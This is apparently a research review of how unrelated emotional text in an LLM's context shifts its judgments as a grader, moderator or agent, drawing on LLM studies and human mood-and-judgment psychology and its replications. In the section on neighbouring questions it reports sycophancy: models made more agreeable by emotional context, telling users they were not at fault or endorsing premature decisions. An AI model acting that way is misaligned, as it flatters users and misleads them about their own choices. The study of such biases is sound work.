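# Incidental Emotional Content in Context and Its Effect on the Judgments of Language Models

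## What incidental emotional content is and where model judges meet it

Incidental emotional content is emotionally charged text that a language model reads while making an unrelated judgment. Large language models (LLMs) now grade essays, review code, moderate comments and handle complaints, often with other people's messages still in their context. Psychologists have long studied how a mood with one cause affects people's judgments about something else. Most research on the similar problem in LLMs dates from 2025 and 2026.

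Suppose a university uses a model to grade essays. The model receives an essay on the causes of the First World War just after a message from a different student, who writes that her father has died and that she cannot face the coming week. It gives the essay 68 out of 100. An administrator then runs the same essay through the same model with the same instructions, but this time the message before it is from a student asking which room Thursday's seminar is in. The model gives the essay 72. The marks are invented, but they illustrate the kind of case this report covers, since the essay is identical both times and neither message is about it.

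The four points may come from the bereavement, or simply from the presence of earlier text. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, collected 180 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course and had the model Grok grade the first 50 both in separate fresh sessions and in one running conversation. The running conversation shifted the grades (p < 0.001) and changed how students ranked. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the two methods ranked students consistently, was 0.374 between fresh sessions and a conversation that took the files in alphabetical order. The earlier material in the conversation was ordinary coursework and the grades it had received. Other students' work can therefore shift a grade even when it mentions no bereavement, and a test for emotion has to show an effect beyond that.

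### Incidental and integral emotion

The terms "integral" and "incidental" come from the psychology of decision making. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) defines integral feelings as those that arise from the decision at hand, like the fear of losing money when choosing between investments. Incidental feelings are present at the time but should not affect the decision, like the investor's nerves about giving a speech that afternoon. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) describes someone eating ice cream in a sunny park who meets a charity worker with a photograph of a starving child. The feelings stirred up by the photograph are integral to the decision to donate, while the good mood from the sunshine is incidental.

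Applied to text, incidental emotion is emotion, or emotional text, whose cause has no bearing on the judgment. Integral emotion comes from the thing being judged or provides information about it. Integral emotion can still lead to a bad judgment. Lerner and colleagues give the example of a person who is afraid to fly and drives instead, at a higher risk of death per mile.

Whether a message is incidental or integral depends on the judgment being made. The bereaved student's message is irrelevant to judging a stranger's essay, but it is the main evidence for deciding whether to grant her an extension she has asked for.

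It is harder to tell whether emotional content is incidental in loan files. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, use a mortgage case in which the rules require a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672. A vivid account of housing insecurity and personal danger does not change the score, so the right decision is still to deny the loan. The hardship is incidental only because the rule requires denial below 680. If the lender had discretion to weigh the applicant's ability to repay, the account would be relevant as information about income. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that a hardship story might point to financial instability and that a patient's distress may reflect how ill the patient is.

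In moral judgments, the line between incidental and relevant emotional content is also unclear. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories before moral dilemmas, but first excluded extreme stories, such as the death of a family member. A death could plausibly excuse someone from their usual duties, so a model that judged that person more gently would be reasoning well.

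One way to sort doubtful cases is to restate the emotional text in neutral language and ask whether a careful judge should still consider it. A lender with discretion should still consider "The applicant lost her job in March," but "A different student's father has died" has no bearing on an essay grade. The method fails when the feeling is itself the evidence, as with a patient's pain at a hospital's front desk.

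### Contexts, judges and agents

A model's context is all the input it has when it produces an answer: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or stored notes, and the item to be judged. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes the probabilities for each token from all the text before it. Tags mark which parts of the text are instructions and which are documents, but the tags are input too, so the model separates the item from the text around it only as far as it learned to in training.

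That makes influence possible but not inevitable, since a model can learn to give a passage almost no weight. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports an unintended influence from ordinary reading and research tasks, which shifted models' stated beliefs more strongly and consistently than their behavior. Giving a model only the sentences most relevant to the topic did not produce the same degree of change, which suggests that the shift did not come from a few relevant sentences.

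An LLM judge is a language model that grades, scores, ranks or approves items. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where *x* is the item, *C* is the context around it (the prompt template, often with earlier dialogue), ⊕ is whatever way of combining the two the designer has chosen, and *E* is the verdict. The verdict may be a score, a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a preference between two answers. In this notation the administrator kept *x* fixed, swapped one *C* for another and looked at *E*. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, the proper comparison is between the whole spread of verdicts under each context. Two single grades tell very little.

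Judges of this kind already do consequential work, with uneven reliability. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a system that grades exams that students take by chatting with a model. When its two authors had another model regrade the exams, the new grades matched the originals exactly in 35% of 40 cases and fell within one grade level in 80%. Regrading with the original model showed that the gap came from the grading procedure, not the change of model. When the two authors graded ten cases by hand, they agreed exactly on six. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that an upgrade within one model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, so a test repeated months later may give different results if the model has been upgraded.

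An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, often with tools, and receives their results. A customer-service agent might look up an order, read the refund policy, question the customer and issue the refund. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 such tasks in ten domains, including airlines, banking and telehealth. The simulated customers may be angry, afraid, disgusted, sad or pleased, while the underlying task stays the same. A customer's anger does not change what the policy allows, but it is relevant to how the agent should conduct the conversation, because a dissatisfied customer can end it.

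Emotional content poses a further risk for agents because their early actions change what they read next, whereas a judge's work can end with its verdict. A needless refusal can provoke an angry reply, which then stays in the context for every later step.

### How unrelated emotional text gets in

The administrator's case is an example of batch processing, the simplest way incidental emotional content reaches a model judge. Operators often run many items through one conversation because it uses fewer tokens, and so costs less, than opening a new session for each. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this practice with twelve models on code review, content moderation and judgments about healthy meals. After a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts, the probability of a "no" moved by about five percentage points on average. The study varied the earlier verdicts, not the emotion in the earlier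 items, but a distressed message could affect later judgments through the same conversation history, and moderation queues contain many such messages.

Emotional content can also enter through retrieval-augmented generation, a method many systems use to search a collection of documents and add the results to the context before the model answers. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, ran an emotion classifier over 10 million web documents and found most of them neutral or happy, with a long tail of other emotions. A search for flood insurance terms can easily return a survivor's account along with the policy wording. *TA-RAG* (2026), which uses community healthcare and peer support as its example, argues that answers pick up the style of retrieved documents, and that an instruction about tone does little to counter pages of text in a different tone. That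 argument is about how the answer sounds and does not address whether the documents' tone also affects the model's verdict.

Stored memory can bring text from weeks earlier into a model's context. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep notes about a user across conversations. Current designs usually paste these notes as text into the system context, which comes before the conversation, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A note about the user's divorce may therefore sit above a request to score three suppliers' bids. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) attributes the problem to this flat design, which makes every memory available at once, whether or not the query calls for it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often notes from one part of a user's life improperly affected answers about another, and found a median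 failure rate of 53% across 18 models. They had searched for combinations of notes and questions that cause failures, so the figure describes hard cases rather than everyday use. They did not examine emotional notes separately, although their categories include intimate relationships and private thoughts.

Customer support produces a lot of emotional text. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 680,676 chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, where an LLM-based agent handled some standardized requests under human supervision. Monitoring software passed a chat to its human supervisor for reasons that included customer frustration. The frustration is integral to judging that chat because it suggests the service is failing. It becomes incidental when a model reads it while judging another customer's claim, as can happen when the model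 reviews a day's transcripts in one session or looks up similar past cases before deciding a refund.

The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can also carry emotional material, such as a harsh persona for a grader or a line about the user's state of mind. Anyone who only compares a harsh prompt with a mild one could mistake the effect of an instruction for an effect of tone. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, graded a computer vision exam taken by 570 students under 171 configurations and found that a preamble in the grader's prompt badly damaged some results. They traced the damage to two sentences about withholding credit, not to the preamble's tone. One of these, "never give partial credit", alone made two of the three models they probed stop grading.

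### Three neighboring questions

Much of the work on emotion and language models studies other effects, most often sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, and its results may not apply to incidental emotional content. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used system prompts to tell seven models that the user had been feeling an emotion such as loneliness or joy. All seven became more likely to tell users they were not at fault in a dispute where the same model, judging independently, had found them at fault. *Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) compared neutral and distressed users who were about to act too soon. When users were distressed, average endorsement rose from 27.9 to 41.8 on the study's scale, as scored by an independent judge model, though Claude Opus showed no significant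 change. In both studies the emotion is the user's, which gives a model trained to be considerate an obvious reason to soften its answer. In the grading case, the bereaved student is not the user and has no opinion about the essay.

Incidental emotional content also differs from deliberate appeals, the emotional sentences that some people add to a request in the hope of a better answer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put first-person emotional sentences in front of questions from six benchmarks, including mathematics and medicine, and usually saw only small changes in accuracy. Those sentences expressed the speaker's attitude toward the assistant solving the problem. Incidental text doesn't address the assistant this way, and nobody wrote it to change the outcome.

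A judge may also prefer an answer because it sounds cheerful, or mark it down because it sounds angry. This tone is part of *x*, the item, and a rubric for customer emails might properly reward it. Incidental emotion is in *C* instead. A researcher can test for a tone preference by rewriting the answer, but must leave the answer unchanged to test for incidental emotion.

### Valence, arousal and the matter of feeling

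Researchers mainly describe emotional text by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, and its arousal, which is how intense or activated it is. Anger and excitement are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal. Shaw and colleagues drew their stories from a database in which human readers had rated each text's valence and arousal from 1 to 9. They called a story negative if its valence was between 1 and 4, neutral if it was between 4 and 6, and positive if it was 6 or higher. A story about a foul smell counted as negative, and one about getting ready for work counted as neutral.

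Considering the second dimension, intensity, helps avoid a common misreading. If a furious complaint lowers a grade and a timetable query does not, the cause could be the complaint's unpleasantness or its intensity. An excited message about a lottery win would help to tell them apart, because it is intense but pleasant. The two dimensions still don't distinguish every emotion. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and can both be intense, yet Lerner and colleagues describe experiments in which they pushed people's estimates of risk in opposite directions. A study that reports only "negative text" may therefore have averaged over emotions with opposite effects.

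Emotional content could affect a model's judgments even if the model feels nothing. In the human experiments, a sad story changes a person's mood, and the leading explanations hold that this mood affects the judgment. With a model, we can observe only the text that goes in and the behavior that comes out. The bereavement message could lower a grade because words about loss make severe words more probable, or because the model infers that the operator wants a solemn tone. It could also raise the grade if training has linked grief to leniency. A shift in either direction would matter to the student who wrote the essay.

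## How mood shifts human judgment, and when people discount it

Much of the theory about incidental emotion in people goes back to two small experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983). The experiments tested whether a passing mood changes how people rate their lives as a whole, and whether it still does once people have another explanation for the mood.

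### Sad memories, rain and life satisfaction

The first experiment had 61 undergraduates. As Schwarz and Clore recalled in *Mood as Information* (2003), the students sat in a small, dark, soundproof room built for hearing experiments on monkeys, and believed they were in a study of memory for sound. The experimenters told some students that earlier students had felt tense and depressed in the room, told others that earlier students had felt elated there, and gave a control group no such information. Everyone listened to piano notes and had 25 minutes to wait before a recognition test. To fill the time, each student described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail, then answered general questions about their satisfaction with life.

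Students who had described a sad event rated their lives lower than students who had not. But if they believed the room made people feel depressed, they were as satisfied as the others. For students who had described a happy event, what they believed about the room made no difference.

The room was an elaborate ruse, so Schwarz and Clore repeated the test with a more ordinary influence on mood, the weather. An interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town telephoned 84 people from the student directory. She made some calls on the first two sunny spring days after a long gray spell, and others several days into a new period of rain. She didn't mention the weather to some people, asked others in passing, "By the way, how's the weather down there?", and told the rest that the study was about how weather affects mood. People reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days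 than on rainy ones, but only when the interviewer hadn't mentioned the weather.

The interviewer also asked about current mood at the end of the call. Schwarz (1989) notes in *Feelings as information* that drawing attention to the weather weakened the link between mood and life satisfaction but did not change people's moods. People who had just told the interviewer that it was raining no longer counted their gloom as evidence about their lives. Psychologists call this discounting, meaning that a mood affects a judgment less once the person sees that the mood has an unrelated source.

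The size of the weather effect is hard to believe. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts it at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is larger than the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse (about 1.5). The original study split 84 people across six combinations of weather and wording, about 14 per group, and groups that small often produce exaggerated effects. Much larger surveys have since found no effect of weather on life satisfaction.

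### Risk estimates after bad news

In the same year, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published a study closer to a language model's situation, because its emotional material was text. They had people read newspaper stories chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. Readers of the sad stories gave higher estimates than readers of the happy ones.

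According to Schwarz, reading about a case of cancer raised people's estimates for accidents and divorce as much as their estimates for cancer. If the story had worked by supplying facts about cancer or vivid examples of it, the cancer estimates should have risen most.

Johnson and Tversky compared good moods with bad ones, as most researchers did at the time. Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, doubted that all unpleasant emotions would act alike, and tested fear against anger. They measured how prone 97 undergraduates were to each emotion, rather than inducing it, using two questionnaires for fear and two for anger. They then asked the students to guess how many deaths resulted from each of the 12 causes on Johnson and Tversky's list. As a reference point, the students learned that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year. The guesses ranged over several orders of magnitude,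 so Lerner and Keltner took logarithms before combining them into one score, to keep a few enormous guesses from dominating it.

Students prone to fear also tended to be prone to anger (r = 0.48), which could have hidden opposite effects, so Lerner and Keltner put both traits into one regression. Fear predicted higher estimates (t = 2.39) and anger predicted lower ones (t = −2.00). With 97 students, a t of −2.00 only just passes the usual threshold for significance. A study of lasting traits also can't show that a momentary feeling changes a judgment. Fearful people might give higher estimates because they have lived through more danger, although Lerner and Keltner cite evidence that anger-prone people lead riskier lives.

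In their next paper, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they induced the emotions as well as measuring them, to test whether the emotions affected judgment. Fearful people again made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. Angry people viewed risk more like happy people than like fearful people.

### Five explanations

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for results like these. To compare them, imagine a teacher who learns that her car needs an expensive repair and then grades a middling essay.

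According to Schwarz and Clore's affect-as-information theory, she treats her feeling as evidence. Grading the essay point by point is laborious, so she implicitly asks herself how she feels about it, and she feels bad. She can't tell from the feeling itself what caused it, so she takes it as a reaction to the essay and marks the essay down. She need not consciously decide that the essay caused the feeling. Schwarz and Clore argue that people assume whatever comes to mind is relevant to what they are thinking about, and stop relying on it only when something makes them doubt its relevance.

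According to Schwarz, people rely on their feelings this way when the judgment is itself about whether they like something, when they have little other information, when the task is too complex to work through piece by piece, or when they are short of time or attention. The teacher's mood should therefore matter less for a spelling test than for an overall impression of style.

Mood-congruent priming explains the low grade through memory. A bad mood makes unpleasant memories and concepts easier to retrieve. When the teacher reads an ambiguous sentence, the first description that comes to mind might be "timid", when on another day it would have been "careful". When she settles on a grade, she thinks of the essay's weak points first and stops searching once she has enough to decide, so she bases her judgment on a biased sample of the evidence. In this account, the mood affects the grade only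 by bringing unpleasant material to mind, and anything else that brought up the same material would have the same effect.

Joseph Forgas's affect infusion model, published in 1995, combines these two mechanisms and specifies when each applies. If the teacher has a settled answer, such as a mark from an earlier reading, or is aiming for a particular result, her mood should have little influence. If she makes a quick overall judgment, she may use her feeling as information. If the essay is unusual and she has to work out what she thinks of it, priming can influence her more, because she draws on more memories and associations. The model therefore predicts that careful thought about a difficult case can increase the effect of mood.

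A fourth explanation is that mood affects how long she keeps working. Leonard Martin and colleagues proposed that people use mood to decide when to stop, and that its meaning depends on the question they are asking. In a 1993 experiment, they had people in good or bad moods read about a person's behavior and stop when they chose. People in good moods stopped sooner when told to stop once they had enough information, but people in bad moods stopped sooner when told to stop once they no longer enjoyed the task. A teacher asking herself "Have I read enough to be sure?" might thus read more closely because of her car, which could raise or lower the grade depending on what she finds.

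Lerner and Keltner's explanation, appraisal tendencies, is that the effect on the teacher's judgment depends on which unpleasant emotion she feels. An appraisal is a person's reading of how certain a situation is, who controls it and who is responsible. Anger comes with a sense that someone else is to blame, that people control events and that one knows what happened. Fear comes with uncertainty and a sense that circumstances determine what happens. Lerner and Keltner argue that each emotion inclines people to appraise the next situation in the same way. If the teacher is angry at her mechanic, she may blame a weak paragraph on the student's carelessness. If she is afraid that she cannot pay, she may worry more about whether the student will pass the course.

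### Where the explanations disagree

Affect-as-information and mood-congruent priming both predict that a bad mood leads to more negative evaluations, so finding that effect doesn't distinguish between them. Schwarz uses three other comparisons to do so.

If people use their mood as evidence, giving them an unrelated cause for it should weaken its influence. If mood works by priming sad memories, blaming the room should make no difference, because those memories have the same implications for one's life either way. Schwarz and Clore deliberately designed their first experiment to favor priming, since describing a sad event brings sad material to mind directly. The story about the room still removed the mood's effect. They did not measure what the students remembered, so selective recall may also have occurred, but it does not seem to have determined the ratings.

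Priming should be strongest when the emotional material and the judgment share a topic, because the material then brings relevant content to mind as well as a mood. Johnson and Tversky did not find this with their cancer stories. Clore and colleagues had people imagine a pleasant or unpleasant date or vacation, then read an ambiguous description of a person or a resort. People in good moods judged both more favorably, whether or not the imagined event matched the description in topic.

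The timing of the mood also matters. Clore and colleagues used hypnosis to put people in one mood while they read about a stranger. After a first rating of the stranger, people were put in the same or a different mood and gave a second. The second rating depended only on their mood when they gave it, even though memory research suggests that people recall material best in the mood in which they learned it.

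These results support affect-as-information for broad evaluations, though most come from its proponents. They also suggest that studies of language models, whose emotional input always has a topic, could use judgments about unrelated topics as a control. If a sad story about cancer raises only the estimate for cancer, the shift may come from the story's subject and not its sadness.

Affect-as-information and appraisal tendencies make different predictions about anger. Schwarz and Clore argue that specific emotions should spread less than moods, because people usually know what they are angry about. In an experiment Schwarz cites, Gallagher and Clore (1985) used hypnosis to make people afraid or angry. Fear changed judgments of risk but not blame, and anger changed judgments of blame but not risk. Lerner and Keltner, however, found that anger lowered judgments of risk. If angry text doesn't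 change a model's risk estimates, the result fits Gallagher and Clore's finding but not Lerner and Keltner's.

Mood can also change how people think without making them harsher. Schwarz and Clore describe an experiment in which sad participants examined the arguments and happy ones did not. Their group had expected sad people to be too preoccupied to follow an argument closely. Robert Sinclair reported in 1988 that sadness also reduced halo effects, in which one good or bad quality affects the judgment of all the others. Schwarz's explanation is that a bad mood signals a problem, and problems call for attention to detail. A sad grader might therefore give more accurate grades, and a test that measured only whether grades fell would miss the change.

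The direction of mood's effect on a judgment can depend on the question. Martin and his colleagues pointed out that happy people asked how well a story saddened them will probably rate it poorly. Schwarz and Clore replied that the good mood still makes the story seem pleasant, but a pleasant story fails by that standard. Either way, the good mood lowers the rating, which matters to anyone who tests a grader on horror fiction or tragic poetry.

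### When people discount a mood

The story about the room gave students a false explanation for their mood, which really came from the memory they had just described. The question about the weather pointed to what Schwarz and Clore took to be the true cause. Both had the same result, which suggests that people can discount a mood without knowing its real source, as long as they have a plausible one that is irrelevant to the judgment.

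An explanation can also make a feeling count for more. Someone who feels sad in a room that supposedly makes people elated may conclude that their life must be going badly. Schwarz and Clore call this augmentation and report that it occurred in the first experiment. Schwarz, Servay and Kumpf (1985) found both effects in heavy smokers, who took an inert pill and then watched a frightening film about the harms of smoking. Smokers who believed the pill had arousing side effects were less determined to cut down, while those who believed it was a tranquilizer were more determined. The groups still differed in how much they reported smoking each day over the following two weeks.

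The smokers' fear was integral, because it came from the danger they were judging, and discounting it made their judgment worse. Telling a person or a model to disregard emotion can also worsen their judgment when the emotion is relevant.

Naming a feeling can by itself weaken its effect. In a 1988 study that Schwarz describes, Keltner and Audrain had people recall a sad event, then asked some what emotions they felt and others where and when the event had happened. Those who named their emotions reported higher life satisfaction than the others, although both groups were in a sad mood. Schwarz suggests that naming an emotion leads people to think of its specific cause, which makes the feeling seem less relevant to anything else.

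In both of the 1983 experiments, people discounted only bad moods. Schwarz and Clore first explained that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so a bad mood is unusual and people look for a reason for it. If so, an unexplained bad mood should have distracted people from other tasks, but the opposite happened in the experiment on arguments. Schwarz and Clore later wrote that their early thinking "needed revision". A simpler explanation is possible for the weather study. Simonsohn observes that its effect came from unusually low ratings on rainy days, not high ones on sunny days. If good weather didn't raise ratings, people had no effect of a good mood to discount.

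People also differ in how readily they trace a feeling to its source. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, Yip and Côté (2013) studied emotion-understanding ability, which includes being able to tell which events caused one's emotions. In their first experiment, unrelated anxiety reduced risk taking more among people with less of this ability. Such people could differ in other ways too, so an experiment that supplied the missing knowledge is stronger evidence. Participants were made anxious by having to prepare an impromptu speech, then decided whether to sign up for a flu clinic (PsyBlog, *High Emotional Intelligence Dramatically Improves Decision-Making*). Telling people with low ability that their anxiety had nothing to do with the decision was enough to stop it from influencing them (innovations-report, *Higher Emotional Intelligence leads to better decision-making*).

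Knowing about mood effects in general seems to help people less than a reminder at the right moment. In *Incidental feelings*, Schwarz (2009) reports that he still misreads his own feelings under gloomy skies, some 25 years after he studied the effect. One anecdote is weak evidence, but it fits the theory that people discount a feeling when they notice its source, and that knowing moods can mislead is not enough.

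Discounting alone is not strong evidence that a feeling affected a judgment. Schwarz and Clore note that people also set aside an idea when they realize that an earlier task put it into their heads, and an idea need not involve any mood. In the 1983 experiment, the room could explain people's feelings but not the sad memory. By contrast, a warning such as "the last message came from a different student" applies to both the message's content and its emotion. If that warning reduced the shift in a model's grades, it would show that the model can set the text aside, but not whether the text's content or its emotion had caused the shift.

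### Accountability and unfinished anger

Expecting to justify a judgment can also reduce a mood's influence, even when nobody has mentioned the mood. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) found that anger from one event made people more punitive in unrelated tort cases, which are civil claims for harm, but that the effect was weaker when people expected to have to justify their judgments. Bodenhausen, Kramer and Süsser (1994) found that happiness made people rely more on stereotypes, but less so if they were accountable.

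Lerner and Keltner explain both results by saying that accountable people monitor how they reach a judgment, notice that their feelings are irrelevant and discount them. They limit the claim to certain kinds of accountability. Accountable people may instead study the facts more closely, which would reduce the effect of mood whether or not they noticed it. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by adding a condition in which participants are told the source of their anger but are not asked to justify their judgments.

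If accountability reduces the influence of mood by making people think harder, it conflicts with the affect infusion model, in which careful thought can increase that influence. Both could be right if the effect depends on the kind of thinking. Checking whether each piece of evidence is relevant should reduce mood's influence, while searching memory for more associations could increase it. A language model told to "think carefully" might do either, so the instruction could weaken or strengthen the effect.

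Anger can also lose its influence once its cause is resolved. Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) showed people a crime and varied whether the perpetrator was punished or escaped punishment on a technicality. Anger at the crime led to harsher judgments in unrelated cases only when the perpetrator went unpunished. Participants interviewed afterwards firmly believed that the outcome of the first case had not influenced them. A complaint that ends with a refund may therefore affect later judgments differently from an unresolved one, even if both contain the same angry words.

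### Predictions for a model test

The human research leads to four predictions about models, each testable by comparing emotional text with neutral text of similar length and form.

| Prediction | Explanation behind it | Pattern to look for in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction follows valence | Affect-as-information; mood-congruent priming | Unpleasant text lowers grades and raises risk estimates; pleasant text has the opposite effect |
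| Emotions of the same valence differ | Appraisal tendencies | Fearful text raises risk estimates, while angry text lowers them and increases blame |
| Ambiguous items shift more | Affect-as-information; affect infusion model | Borderline essays move more than clearly good or bad ones, and verdicts fixed by a numerical rule barely move |
| Naming the source weakens the effect | Discounting | A note that the earlier message concerns someone else reduces the shift, perhaps only for unpleasant text |

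## Which human findings held up in replication

Three of the studies behind these predictions had fewer than 100 participants each, so they could have missed real effects or exaggerated them. Psychologists have since repeated some of the best-known experiments with far more people and pooled the results of many studies in meta-analyses. Mood's effect on life satisfaction and disgust's effect on moral judgment both shrank to little or nothing. The evidence that fear makes people more cautious has held up better, though much of it is not about incidental fear.

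### Life satisfaction and the weather

Simonsohn compares Schwarz and Clore's weather study with two much larger data sets. The first matches weather records to 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey, and he reports that weather had basically no effect on life satisfaction. The second comes from Lucas and Lawless (2013), who studied about a million Americans and also found no effect.

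Simonsohn checked whether differences between the big surveys and the original study might explain a null result. The original effect came from the rainy days, which followed other rainy days, so it doesn't seem to depend on the first sunny days of spring lifting mood more than another sunny day in summer. Lucas and Lawless also found no larger effect when the weather was unusual for the season or different from the days before. The Australians had answered many other questions first, so they might already have blamed their mood on something else. Simonsohn points out that the Illinois students were also hours into their day when the phone rang, and had presumably already been judging their friends and classes. The national sample doesn't seem to have given noisier answers, since the Australian answers varied slightly less than the students'. The Australian survey had also followed the same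 people over time, which let the researchers remove lasting differences between them.

Schwarz made a different objection in an email to Simonsohn. He said that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood, and that the big surveys didn't measure mood. This is a fair objection, because sunshine may barely change people's moods even if mood changes how they rate their lives. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could be right even if the weather result is wrong. Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the link between mood and life satisfaction more directly in nine studies and found effects that were small at best.

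This also weakens the evidence for discounting. People can discount a mood only if it was affecting their judgment, so if the original effect was a fluke of small groups, its disappearance when the interviewer mentioned the weather may have been a fluke too.

Weather may have a small effect on reported life satisfaction. In *Can sunshine make you happier?*, Dolan (2025) describes a very large Chinese study in which people reported slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days. A large enough survey can detect differences too small to matter, and any difference in these data is far smaller than the original 1.7 points.

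### Disgust and moral judgment

Disgust is useful for testing whether feelings alone can change a moral judgment. Anger usually comes with the thought that somebody has done wrong, but people can be disgusted by rotting food without blaming anyone. If disgust from an unrelated source makes people condemn a shoplifter more harshly, the feeling itself seems to be the cause.

*Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) reported four experiments in which disgust appeared to make moral judgments more severe. Participants smelled a bad odor, sat at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a disgusting film clip. In the last three experiments, the effect appeared only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

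Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If essay grades had a standard deviation of ten points, this effect would shift the average grade by about one point.

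Even this figure may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of studies with positive results to be published more often than studies without them. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Small studies vary widely by chance, so some should land well above the true effect and others well below it. Landy and Goodwin found small published studies with large effects, but many of the low results seemed to be missing. After a procedure called trim-and-fill added the ten studies it estimated were missing, the average was −0.01.

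Trim-and-fill is a rough method because it relies on estimates of studies assumed to be missing. Small studies can also differ from large ones for reasons other than publication bias, such as using a stronger smell. The interval around the corrected figure runs from −0.12 to 0.10, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

The effect also depended on how disgust was induced. Bad tastes and smells had the largest effects, pictures and films had smaller ones, and recalling, imagining or reading about something disgusting had essentially none. Reading is the closest human counterpart to a message in a model's context, but the comparison is loose because a model might respond to the words directly, without first feeling disgust.

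Some of the inductions may have worked through something other than disgust. The film clip, from *Trainspotting*, shows a drug addict searching a filthy toilet for his drugs, and viewers may disapprove of him as well as feel sick. People seated at a greasy desk may resent the experimenter who put them there. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper bound on the effect of disgust. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offenses with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The people with a hand in ice water gave the harshest judgments, which suggests that discomfort alone can produce the harsher judgments that researchers had credited to disgust.

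### The bitter drink

In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water and asked them to judge several moral offenses. Among the 54 people analyzed, the bitter drink made judgments harsher by *d* = 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with the sweet drink. Both effects were roughly ten times the average in the meta-analysis.

*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 replications with 1,137 participants in the United States and Europe. Each participant drank one of the drinks in one go, judged half of the stories, drank again and judged the rest. The stories included a man who eats his dead dog, a politician who takes bribes and a student who steals library books. The researchers told participants that the study was about arm movements.

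| Drink | How disgusting it was (1–7) | How wrong the acts were (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter herbs | 5.84 | 70.65 |
| Water | 1.36 | 68.94 |
| Fruit punch | 1.95 | 71.29 |

Participants who had the bitter drink found it revolting, but they judged the stories much as those who had water or punch did. The standardized difference was 0.10 compared with water and −0.05 compared with punch, and both confidence intervals included zero. Ghelfi and colleagues also examined whether the original experiment could have detected effects this small. They calculated that it would have had a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5, and both new estimates were significantly below that.

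One of their analyses was more favorable to the original finding. In a regression on individual participants, judgments were significantly harsher after the bitter drink than after water. They were not significantly harsher than after punch, so the difference from water may come from drinking something with a flavor. Researchers who used only water as a control would have attributed that difference to disgust.

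*Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) describes three replications, with 1,239 participants, that also found no effect of disgust on unethical behavior. Each replication used a different way of causing disgust and a different measure of unethical behavior.

### Fear, risk and football

Emotion has more consistent effects in studies of risk. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, pooled 136 effects and found that fear was associated with higher risk estimates and fewer risky choices, with an average correlation of 0.22. That corresponds to a *d* of about 0.45, four times the uncorrected figure for disgust.

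But the meta-analysis combined people who were already anxious, including patients with anxiety disorders, with people whom researchers had frightened for the study. An anxious patient's avoidance of a gamble is weak evidence of how an unrelated scary story would affect someone else. The results also varied widely between studies, for unclear reasons. The average supports the prediction that fear raises risk estimates, but it is a poor estimate of how much incidental fear raises them.

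The same problem affects research on disgust. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a respectable correlation of 0.23 between sensitivity to disgust and harshness of moral judgment. This correlation could exist even if incidental disgust had no effect. As Landy and Goodwin point out, strict people may notice more body odor and dog mess because they mind more when others break the rules of hygiene.

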